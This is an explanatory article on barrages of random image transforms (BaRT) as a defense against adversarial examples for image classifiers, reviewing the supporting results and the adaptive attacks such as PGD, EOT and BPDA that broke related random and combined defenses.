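# Barrages of random image transforms as a defense against adversarial examples

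## Adversarial images, random preprocessing and the attacks used to test it

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately made small changes to so that the classifier mislabels it. A change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into an absurd one. Researchers have proposed many defenses against such inputs, and other researchers have broken most of them.

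A random transform defense distorts every picture at random before the network classifies it. It might rotate the picture, blur it, add noise or compress it, and it makes a new random choice each time. A barrage is a random transform defense that applies many distortions in sequence, randomly choosing which ones to use, their order and their strength. The best known is the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which appeared in 2019. The hope behind all random transform defenses is that an attacker cannot tailor a perturbation to unpredictable distortions.

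### What counts as an attack, and what a failed one proves

To make "slightly" precise, researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε is usually given as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 16/255, an attacker can change a pixel value of 100 to anything from 84 to 116. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this limit matches real threats poorly, since real attackers don't have to obey it. They keep it because it makes claims testable, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

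Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker can read the model, including its weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or attack a substitute and hope that the images that fool it also fool the target. Carlini and colleagues treat the white-box case as the proper test, since a defense that survives white-box attackers also survives weaker ones, but not vice versa.

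Carlini and colleagues follow a principle from cryptography that the method should be public, but the defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and queries cannot extract it. Random numbers drawn afresh at every prediction meet these conditions, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. The white-box attacker of a barrage therefore knows the full list of transforms and their probabilities, but not the particular draw.

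The usual score is adversarial accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. True robustness is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers normally can't compute this for large networks, so they measure adversarial accuracy under the best attack they have. That gives an upper bound on true robustness, which a better attack may lower.

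The bound can be loose when the attack is weak. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) tuned a barrage on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection. The model classified 89% of clean images correctly. A standard attack reduced its accuracy to about 71%, while their own attack, with the same budget of 16/255 and against the same model, reduced it to 6%.

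Testing with random noise cannot replace testing with an attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for one.

### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks turn the machinery of training against the model. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the network's output disagrees with the correct label, and lowers it by adjusting the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. It repeats one update:

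xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xᵢ), y) ) )

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, y is its correct label, f is the network and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL contains one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. The sign function keeps only the direction of each number, +1 or −1, and α is the step size. The projection, Proj, moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's edge and keeps all values in the valid range.

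With ε = 16/255 and α = 4/255, an attack that starts from the unaltered image moves a pixel value of 100 to 104, 108, 112 and then 116 if the gradient at that pixel stays positive. The projection then holds the value at 116. If the gradient later turns negative, the value drops back to 112. The attack updates every pixel this way at once, typically for dozens to thousands of steps. In practice it often starts from a random point within the budget, and attackers may restart it from several.

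Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients alone is unlikely to do much better than PGD. Their networks contained no randomness, however, so PGD could follow an exact gradient at each step. They also used PGD for defense, by training networks on the adversarial examples it finds. This method, called adversarial training, is the usual benchmark for other defenses.

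### A classifier that changes at every call

A random transform defense puts a function t in front of the network, so that the output for an image x becomes

f(t(x; θ))

where θ stands for all the random choices and the program draws it afresh for each prediction. In a barrage, t is a chain of k transforms, each working on the output of the one before. For every link in the chain, θ fixes the type of transform, its strength and, in the version of Sitawarin and colleagues, whether the program applies it or skips it. Their tuned defense had 18 types to choose from and k = 14. That allows some 267 trillion ordered selections before one even counts the strengths, so an attacker cannot simply try them all.

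A single random draw makes for an unsteady classifier. The defender therefore usually makes n copies of the image, transforms each independently, and combines the n outputs. Averaging the class probabilities gives

gₙ(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ σ( f(t(x; θᵢ)) )

The network's raw output f is a list of scores called logits, one per class. The softmax function σ converts them into probabilities that add up to one. As n grows, gₙ approaches a fixed value and the prediction becomes steadier. Sitawarin and colleagues used 20 copies per prediction.

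There are three common decision rules for turning n outputs into one label. Majority vote lets every copy name its favourite class and takes the most frequent. Average probability takes the class with the highest mean probability, as in the formula above. Average logit takes the mean of the raw scores instead. They can disagree. Suppose that there are two classes, cat and dog, and three copies of a photo of a cat:

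| Probability of "cat" for the three copies | Majority vote | Average probability of "cat" | Average logit of "cat" minus "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.10 | cat (2 to 1) | 0.40, so dog | −0.60, so dog |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.01 | cat (2 to 1) | 0.54, so cat | −0.61, so dog |

In the upper row, two low-confidence votes for "cat" beat one confident vote for "dog" under majority vote but lose under average probability. In the lower row, only the average logit gives "dog", because logits are unbounded and one extreme copy can outweigh the rest. BaRT uses majority vote, but Sitawarin and colleagues chose average probability for their defense because they found that majority vote reduced its clean accuracy and average logits reduced its robustness.

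### Missing gradients and moving gradients

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels, and computing it means working backwards through the network and then every transform. A barrage interferes with this in two ways.

Some transforms have no usable gradient. For example, rounding every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 turns both 100 and 101 into 96. Such a small change to the input does not affect the output, so the gradient is zero. The chain rule multiplies this zero by the gradients of the other steps, which makes the whole product zero. PGD then cannot update the image, even though there may be adversarial examples nearby. JPEG compression includes this kind of rounding.

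Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) addressed this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker runs the image forward through the real transform, but on the backward pass replaces the transform with a smooth stand-in that behaves roughly the same way. For the rounding example, the simplest stand-in is the identity, the function that leaves its input unchanged. Because 96 is close to 100, the attacker can compute the gradient at the rounded image and apply it to the original. This makes each step slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps. The method depends on how closely the stand-in matches the transform. The identity works well for a transform that barely alters the image, but poorly for a crop or a flip, which moves pixels to other places. In the tests of BaRT, most of the stand-ins were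 small networks trained to imitate the transforms.

The other difficulty arises even when every transform is perfectly smooth. Each call draws a new θ, so each call returns a different gradient, and a step that raises the loss for one draw may lower it for the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT): the attacker aims at the average loss over all draws. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a handful of samples gives an estimate:

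∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x; θ)), y) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L( f(t(x; θⱼ)), y )

The attacker draws n new values of θ at every PGD step, computes n gradients, and uses the sign of their mean. Suppose five draws give gradients of +0.9, −0.4, +0.3, −0.2 and +0.4 at one pixel. The mean is +0.2, so the attacker increases the pixel value. An attacker using only one of these draws would move it the wrong way in two cases out of five. Halving the typical error of the mean takes four times as many independent draws.

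EOT was first developed to make objects that fool a classifier from any angle, and was only later used against defenses. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) averaged over simulated viewpoints, lighting and camera noise to design an adversarial surface pattern for a 3D-printed turtle. The classifier labelled 82 of 100 photographs of the turtle "rifle", a class the researchers had picked at random, and only 2 "turtle". A perturbation can therefore keep working under a wide range of distortions that its maker did not know in advance, which is what a random transform defense needs to prevent.

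Attacks on mildly random defenses may not need EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues attacked a classifier that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. Ten PGD steps with five random draws each succeeded on every image, and so did fifty steps with one draw each. Both attacks used 50 gradient computations. The errors of individual draws partly cancel over many small steps, so ordinary PGD already averages out some of the randomness. However, a barrage of a dozen or more transforms is much noisier than one rotation.

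### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defense causes gradient masking when it makes gradients useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. For example, the rounding transform above can stop PGD without removing any adversarial images. Random transforms can have a similar effect on an attacker who relies on a single random draw.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed several signs of gradient masking. One is a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box attack, even though the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can. Another is an attack that still fails when there is no limit on how much it can change the image, since the attacker could then replace the image with a different one. In both cases, the attack is probably flawed.

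Researchers therefore call for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defense. BPDA and EOT are tools for building such attacks, but they do not guarantee a good one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defenses they examined, although nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. The original testers had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defense without considering what the new one required. The new attacks were usually simpler than the ones they replaced.

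### Three views of the barrage

The disagreement over barrages is largely about which of these lessons applies to them. In the University of Tübingen textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) rank BaRT among the best defenses of 2023, although they accept that attackers can beat a single transform or a modest mixture of them. They argue that the number of possible sequences grows so fast with k that an attacker cannot sample enough of them.

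Sitawarin and colleagues argue that the defense seemed strong only because the attacks used to test it were weak. They say that poor approximations of the transforms and noisy gradient estimates limited the early attacks, and that little robustness remains once an attacker fixes both.

A narrower claim is that barrages help only against limited attackers. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a blog post about their research, accept that randomness hinders a black-box attacker who can make only a few queries, because it adds noise to the search. They find no evidence that random preprocessing works in the white-box setting. BaRT's own evaluation could not test the black-box part of this claim because it included only white-box attacks, according to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020).

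## The case for the barrage: many weak transforms make one strong defense

By 2019, attackers had beaten so many defenses based on image transforms that the approach looked hopeless for ImageNet, even with several transforms combined. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) proposed that a large enough random combination would succeed where small ones had failed. They deliberately built their defense, BaRT, from weak transforms such as cropping and wavelet denoising, which other researchers had published as defenses and attackers had already defeated.

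According to NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, a blog post about the same work, the team could always defeat any of its 25 transforms when it was used alone. Earlier attacks had also broken combinations of up to three defenses. The team therefore tried chains of up to ten transforms.

### The transforms and the draw

The 25 transforms fall into ten groups. The table gives some of the ranges from which the program draws the settings.

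| Group | Number of transforms | Examples of random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Colour precision | 1 | rounds each colour channel to between 8 and 200 levels |
| JPEG compression | 1 | quality 55 to 95 |
| Swirl | 1 | random centre, radius of 10 to 200 pixels |
| Noise | 1 | one of six types of noise |
| Fourier | 1 | removes some frequencies, multiplies the others by 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Zoom | 2 | cuts 10 to 50 pixels from each edge and enlarges the rest |
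| Colour space | 4 | shifts hue by up to 0.05, saturation and brightness by up to 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) |
| Contrast | 3 | evens out the brightness distribution, using 40 to 256 bins |
| Greyscale | 4 | mixes the colour channels with random weights |
| Denoising | 7 | Gaussian blur with a width of 0.1 to 3 pixels, median filter with a radius of 2 to 5 |

The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, so removing frequencies removes patterns of a particular fineness. The second zoom transform, seam carving, cuts out winding paths of unremarkable pixels instead of straight strips. Sitawarin and colleagues get 30 BaRT transforms rather than 25 because they count each type of noise separately.

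Raff and colleagues set these ranges by eye, adjusting them until they felt they could reliably tell what each of ten distorted training images showed. This kept the images legible, but they did not search for the settings that best resist attacks and left that tuning to later research. The same transforms with different settings might therefore make a stronger defense than the original BaRT.

For each image, the program picks k of the ten groups at random, takes one transform from each, and applies them in random order. It never picks the same group twice, so a chain may contain a blur or a median filter but not both. With k = 10, every chain includes all ten groups, and only the choice of transform within each group, the order, and the settings are random.

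The classifier behind the transforms is ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers. Raff and colleagues took a version already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on transformed images. Without this step, the network would first encounter the distortions at prediction time. Mucsányi and colleagues compare the extra computation in training to that of data augmentation, the routine practice of training on altered copies of images. BaRT therefore takes far less computation to train than a network that needs a fresh multi-step attack for every training image.

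Retraining may be a large part of why BaRT works. *Beware the Black-Box* compares it with a defense that resizes and pads images at random but retrains only a small classifier placed after the network's output. Under black-box attack, that defense did little better than an unprotected network, while BaRT did clearly better. The paper's two explanations are that BaRT uses many more kinds of transform and that it retrains every layer.

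### One photograph, five transforms

Suppose an attacker has perturbed a 224 × 224 pixel photo of a kitten by up to 8/255, and k = 5. The program randomly draws the following chain.

1. **Colour precision, with a setting of 20.** Every value moves to the nearest multiple of 12.75. A value of 100 in the clean photo becomes 102. If the attacker had raised it to 108, it would also become 102, and the change would vanish. If the attacker had lowered it to 92, it would become 89, and a change of 8 would have grown to about 13.
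2. **Zoom.** The program cuts 12 pixels from the top, 41 from the bottom, 20 from the left and 35 from the right, then enlarges the rest to the original size. The pixel in row 100 and column 120 lands near row 115 and column 133, and the attacker's pattern is now about a third larger.
3. **Colour space.** Saturation drops by 0.15 and brightness rises by 0.10 across the picture.
4. **Gaussian blur, with a width of 1.3 pixels.** Each pixel becomes a weighted average of its surroundings. If the attacker's pattern alternates between lighter and darker from one pixel to the next, most of it cancels out.
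5. **JPEG compression at quality 70.** More of the fine detail disappears through rounding.

A person would still recognise the kitten, but the perturbation that reaches the network differs greatly from the one the attacker designed. The program might draw swirl, noise, greyscale, contrast and zoom instead for the next prediction. The order also matters, because a median filter removes much of the noise added by earlier steps but cannot remove noise added later.

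### How many chains there are

Mucsányi and colleagues put the number of ordered chains at n!/(n−k)!, where n is here the number of available transforms. For ten transforms out of 25 this gives

25!/15! ≈ 1.2 × 10¹³

or about 12 trillion. The formula assumes, however, that any ten transforms may appear together, including several from the same group. BaRT's rule of one transform per group leaves far fewer. With k = 10, the five larger groups offer 2, 4, 3, 4 and 7 choices, and the ten chosen transforms can come in 10! orders:

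2 · 4 · 3 · 4 · 7 · 10! = 672 · 3,628,800 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁹

That is 2.4 billion chains, almost 5,000 times fewer than the formula gives. With k = 5, the rule leaves about 1.5 million chains instead of 6.4 million.

The random settings more than make up for the loss. A crop that removes 10 to 50 pixels from each of the four edges can take 41⁴ forms, or about 2.8 million, and many other settings vary continuously.

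An attacker does not need to try every combination, however, because EOT works from a sample. The accuracy of its estimate depends on the sample size and how much the draws differ. The total number of possible draws hardly matters, just as a pollster does not need a larger sample for a country with ten times the population. The case for BaRT therefore depends on how differently its chains respond to the same perturbation, since two billion chains that all responded in the same way would give no protection.

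### Why no single perturbation should work

The attacker must choose one perturbation δ before the program draws the transforms. To fool the classifier reliably, the attacker needs a δ within the budget that makes f(t(x + δ; θ)) a wrong label for most values of θ, the random choices.

Raff and colleagues accept that an attacker can defeat any transform that is known in advance, but they argue that different random draws require different perturbations. A fine pattern may fail when the chain includes a blur, and a pattern that works at one position and scale may fail after a crop. Colour changes that mislead the network may disappear when a transform mixes the channels into grey. Each additional transform adds requirements, so fewer perturbations can meet most of them at once. They suggest that, with enough transforms, no perturbation within the budget can.

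This conclusion holds only if the draws conflict almost completely. Suppose raising one pixel value helps the attacker in 60% of draws and does equal harm in the other 40%. The attacker then keeps a net gain of 20% of what the same change would achieve against a known draw. The gain falls to zero only at an even split. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, and small gains at many of them may add up to a wrong label. The 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle shows that some perturbations survive a wide range of distortions.

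Logic alone therefore can't show that BaRT works. Raff and colleagues present the conflict between draws as an intuition and rely on experiments to support it.

### Results on ImageNet

The experiments used ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first choice is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its five highest-ranked choices, so confusing two similar breeds of dog need not count as an error.

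The attacker used PGD with EOT and BPDA. BPDA's imitation networks received the image together with the exact random settings of the draw, so the attack did not have to guess how strong a given swirl had been. NVIDIA gives these results, in percent:

| Model | Clean, top-1 | Clean, top-5 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 78 | 94 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Inception v3 with adversarial training | 78 | 94 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
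| ResNet-50 | 76 | 93 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 5 | 65 | 85 | 16 | 51 |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 10 | 65 | 85 | 36 | 57 |

The attack fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly every image. With ten transforms applied to the input, the same type of network classified 36% of the attacked images correctly, and its top five guesses included the right label for 57%. Going from five transforms to ten more than doubled top-1 accuracy under attack, as expected from the argument about conflicting draws.

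The defense lowered top-1 accuracy on ordinary images from 76% to 65%. It is odd that the accuracy figures for these images are the same with five transforms as with ten, since ten damage a picture more.

BaRT did best against targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. At k = 10 these attacks never succeeded. Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones because the attacker has to reach one particular label out of 999 wrong ones, and the random transforms can easily move the image away from that label.

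Raff and colleagues also raised the perturbation budget to 32/255, which they describe as previously untested. Accuracy fell only slowly as the budget grew, and Mucsányi and colleagues emphasise that the attack could not bring it to zero even at the maximum. They take this as evidence that the defense is strong, but it could also mean that the attack made poor use of the larger budget.

### Long chains or many copies

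A defender with enough compute for nine transforms could apply all nine to one image, three to each of three copies, or one to each of nine copies. Raff and colleagues compared such arrangements for totals from 3 to 16. For totals above ten, they had to drop the rule against using a group of transforms twice.

For top-1 accuracy under attack, applying all the transforms to a single image in one chain generally worked better than dividing the same number among several copies with shorter chains. Targeted PGD attacks also succeeded more often as the chains became shorter. Both results support the paper's central claim, although using several copies was better for top-5 accuracy and for clean images. Few of the arrangements combined a fair number of copies with chains of a useful length, and Raff and colleagues ask for more experiments before anyone draws firm conclusions.

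Using more copies of each image can restore the clean accuracy lost to the transforms. With five transforms per copy, combining the outputs for up to 13 copies brought it back to the level of the ordinary ResNet-50. Under attack, top-5 accuracy rose from 55.4% with one copy to 71.4% with 13, while top-1 accuracy did not improve. The attacker had a budget of 8/255 and received more PGD steps as the number of copies grew, from 40 to 520, so top-5 accuracy rose even though the attack was also given more computation.

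### What the 24-fold gain compares

BaRT is best known for the claim of a 24-fold improvement over earlier work. That figure is the ratio of BaRT's top-1 accuracy under attack (36%) to that of the adversarially trained Inception v3 (1.5%). For top-5 accuracy, the ratio is about ten (57% to 5.5%).

A ratio with such a small denominator is a poor measure of the advantage. Dividing by the undefended Inception v3's 0.7% instead would make the improvement 51-fold, though BaRT would be no better. The difference of 34.5 percentage points is a clearer measure. It is still large, but the two models also have different network designs, so the defense may not account for all of it.

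The baseline was also weak, because it had learned to resist an attack much weaker than the PGD attack in the comparison. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained it with a single-step attack, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value in the direction of its sign. The adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues depends on much stronger training examples that come close to maximising the loss, but attempts to scale it to ImageNet had failed.

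Against the single-step attack, however, the adversarially trained model did better than BaRT. Raff and colleagues report this and note that its makers had trained it for exactly that attack. They add that, according to Kurakin and his co-authors, training against PGD on ImageNet took almost too much computation to carry out and brought no benefit over single-step training, so the baseline was reasonable for its time. But outperforming a model with almost no resistance to PGD does not establish that random transforms beat adversarial training done well.

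### Checks for masked gradients

Gradient masking had misled the makers of earlier defenses, so Raff and colleagues looked for signs of it in their own results. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with 40 PGD steps per image, averaging over 40 random draws at each step, and recorded the gradients.

They first measured the gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient vector. If the norm is close to zero or extremely large, numerical errors can ruin the attack. They then measured how far the direction changed from one step to the next, using the absolute cosine similarity of successive gradients a and b:

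|a · b| / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the two gradients lie along the same line, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The table gives selected results, with k = 0 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

| k | Mean gradient norm | Smallest to largest norm | Mean absolute cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.65 | 0.00 to 330.87 | 0.283 |
| 1 | 21.27 | 0.00 to 108.53 | 0.374 |
| 3 | 6.97 | 0.01 to 60.03 | 0.109 |
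| 5 | 3.92 | 0.12 to 40.88 | 0.066 |
| 7 | 2.32 | 0.16 to 47.31 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.14 to 33.08 | 0.016 |

The gradient norms became smaller as k grew, but they varied over a narrower range and stayed away from zero. Raff and colleagues attribute the narrower range largely to averaging over 40 draws, which dampens extreme values. Smaller norms don't necessarily hurt PGD, because it uses only the sign of each gradient component.

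These figures make a numerical breakdown unlikely, but they don't show that the gradients pointed in a useful direction. An imitation network that approximates its transform badly can still produce a gradient of normal length. Sitawarin and colleagues later found that BaRT's imitation networks had this weakness.

The cosine similarities between successive gradients are more direct evidence for the argument from conflicting draws. The average fell from 0.374 with one transform to 0.016 with ten, and the highest value that Raff and colleagues recorded with ten was 0.145. In attacks against no transform or one, the similarity started low and rose as PGD closed in on a successful perturbation, but with long chains it started near its highest point and fell towards zero after a few steps.

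Raff and colleagues conclude that PGD finds no consistent direction because no single perturbation satisfies the many different transforms. They write that at a similarity of zero, the gradient contains no information and PGD becomes a kind of random search.

The measured cosine similarity of 0.016 at k = 10 is roughly eight times what chance would give, since two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.002. Some of the excess may reflect the smoothness of gradients that have passed through blurs and similar transforms, because smooth patterns vary in fewer independent ways. Many draws may also share a direction to a slight degree. Attacks can still succeed when similarity is low, as PGD fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 almost every time even though the model's average similarity was only 0.283.

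A longer attack gave similar results. With k = 5, a budget of 8/255 and ten draws per step, Raff and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps from 40 to 520. Top-1 accuracy fell only from 19.4% to 18.3%, and top-5 accuracy from 55.4% to 55.0%. They explain that extra steps help little when each one is nearly perpendicular to the last. This rules out the objection that the attack had stopped too early, but not the possibility that better gradients would have helped. Sitawarin and colleagues favour the rival explanation that effective perturbations exist but are hard to find through so much noise. Raff and colleagues call BaRT effective but not perfect, and say that their measurements do not prove it will always succeed.

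### BaRT's reputation after 2019

BaRT remained well regarded for several years. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as one of the few defenses still robust to attacks designed specifically for it, and cites an accuracy of 29% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. That figure is close to the 29.9% that Sitawarin and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 for their own tuned barrage, which leaves out BaRT's non-differentiable transforms. If the 29% comes from their work, it describes a related defense rather than BaRT.

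The original BaRT model has been hard to test independently. Raff and colleagues printed the code for the individual transforms, but Sitawarin and colleagues report that Raff's team, though very helpful with details, could not release its official code or the trained weights. Sitawarin's team had to build and train its own version to attack.

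## The case against: randomized and combined defenses have repeatedly failed under adaptive attack

Raff and colleagues accept that attackers can beat single transforms and small combinations, but they expect a large random combination to withstand attack. Sceptics argue that randomness in any defense makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. They also point to a series of other random and combined defenses that seemed strong until someone designed an attack for them.

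### The argument from the average

The loss of a random classifier on one image varies from draw to draw, but its average over all draws does not:

L̄(x) = E[ L(f(t(x; θ)), y) ]

The sceptics' argument starts from this average.

1. The attacker knows the transforms and their probabilities. For an image x with correct label y, L̄(x) is a single fixed number, so L̄ is a function of the pixels just like the loss of a network without randomness.
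2. The attacker can estimate the gradient of L̄ by sampling, as EOT does.
3. With that gradient, the attacker can run PGD on L̄ as on any other loss.
4. Ordinary networks have adversarial examples close to almost every image, and averaging over distortions gives no general reason for these to disappear.

It follows that randomness slows the attacker down but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

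The last premise is expected to hold but isn't guaranteed, because an average can be more robust than its parts. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this method can certify that a particular decision is robust. Only experiments can show whether the average over a particular set of transforms is robust.

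The argument also does not settle whether the attacker can draw enough samples. Suppose the average gradient at one pixel is 0.05, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. One draw has the correct sign 52% of the time, the average of 400 draws 84% of the time, and the average of 1,600 draws 98% of the time. If the average gradient were 0.5, 16 draws would be enough to reach 98%.

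Athalye and colleagues do not count the extra computation an attack needs as protection. They argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is reasonable for a factor of ten, but a factor of a trillion would matter, since cryptography relies on attacks that are possible in principle but need too much computation in practice. The sceptics therefore need evidence that attacking these defenses remains computationally feasible.

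### Combinations of weak defenses

Two years before BaRT, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reported attacks on three combinations of defenses to test whether several weak defenses make a strong one. None of the combinations used random transforms.

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original picture, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a copy smoothed by a median filter. If the outputs differ too much, the system rejects the picture as adversarial. Its designers expected the two operations to complement each other, because reducing colour levels erases small changes to many pixels and smoothing erases large changes to a few. Both operations later became part of BaRT.

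The second combination has one classifier for all classes and a set of specialists. Each specialist covers either a subset of classes that attacks tend to confuse or the classes outside such a subset, which makes 21 classifiers in total for ten classes. He et al. assembled the third combination themselves from three published detectors of adversarial examples, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it.

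They measured how much an attacker had to distort an image to get past each defense. They used L2 distortion, which is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits.

| Defense | Images | Distortion needed without defense | Against colour reduction alone | Against the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
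| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

Every combination required the attacker to distort the image more than an undefended network would, but none stopped the attack. He et al. call all the distortions small. That is clearly true for CIFAR-10, where a distortion of 0.601 is a typical change of about 3/255 per pixel value. For MNIST, a distortion of 4.76 is a typical change of about 43/255, which a person could notice.

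On CIFAR-10, attacks needed less distortion to fool the full feature squeezing defense than to fool colour reduction alone. This is odd because an image that fools the full defense nearly always has to fool colour reduction too. The attack on colour reduction alone probably missed the smallest perturbations that would have worked.

He and colleagues suggest that combinations fail because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one defense often fools another. When they tested this on the three detectors, images made against the first got past the second in 43% of cases and the third in 96%. Images made against the third got past the first in only 21% of cases and the second in 18%. Transfer was therefore only partial, and the attacker still had to optimise against all three detectors at once.

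Tramèr and colleagues attacked three newer ensembles in 2020, all on CIFAR-10. One gave each network a different binary task and combined the answers like an error-correcting code. Its accuracy under attack fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. Another trained its networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and its accuracy fell from 48% to zero at a perturbation budget of only 0.01, about 2.5/255. The last combined networks that calculate at different levels of numerical precision, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%. The results count against the idea that weak defenses automatically reinforce each other. But these ensembles, too, were small and fixed, so the results provide little evidence about combinations that change at every prediction.

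### Two random defenses of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues' attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Two of the broken defenses, by Xie and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, transformed ImageNet images before classifying them.

The defense of Xie and colleagues enlarges a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position in a black 331 × 331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues tested it with an attack that optimised one perturbation against a small, fixed selection of these combinations. The attack reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images that the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger selection as "computationally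 impossible" and added that it might not converge.

Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted, producing a perturbation that worked for the selected combinations of transforms but failed for others. They instead used EOT, which prevents this by repeatedly drawing new combinations. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0% with a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The attack also reached its randomly chosen target label on every image, even when success required fooling the classifier ten times out of ten.

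According to the appendix by Gao and colleagues, the attack used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each. The defense's designers had considered such sampling impossible, but 30 draws, about 0.24% of the available combinations, were enough because different sizes and positions called for similar changes to the picture.

Guo and colleagues tried five transforms. Cropping with rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, and JPEG compression were already familiar. The fourth, total variance minimisation, drops random pixels and fills the gaps with a smooth reconstruction. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. The best transform kept more than 60% accuracy under the strongest attack Guo and colleagues used, and they stressed the importance of hiding the random choices from the attacker.

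Athalye and colleagues matched the attack to each transform, using EOT for cropping and BPDA with the identity function for colour reduction and JPEG. Total variance minimisation and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so the attack on them combined EOT with BPDA. Even the strongest defense fell to 0% accuracy under perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.05 (about 13/255), the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

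However, Athalye and colleagues broke these transforms one at a time. For combinations, they relied on an earlier finding by He and colleagues that an ensemble is usually not much stronger than its best part. They also report that the defense's designers thought it might do better against an attacker who did not know exactly how the quilting worked.

### Attacks that do not average

Most of the computation in the attacks on random defenses went to averaging over random draws. Gao and colleagues tested whether this averaging was necessary by repeating five published attacks with one draw per step, which switches EOT off. They otherwise changed only settings such as the number and size of steps.

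| Defense | Published attack: steps × draws | Success | Without EOT: steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping (Guo) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000, each a hundredth of the size | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 of the same size | 100% |
| Random removal of neurons (Dhillon) | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 of the same size | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation (Xiao) | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 much smaller steps | 98.4% |
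| Noise-based detector (Roth) | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000, each half the size | 96.1% |

Plain iterative attacks succeeded on at least 96% of images against each of the five defenses. Against resizing and padding, 200 gradient computations were as effective as 30,000. Apart from this reduction, attacking two of the defenses required no change to the size or number of steps. The other three required smaller steps, and two of those also required more steps.

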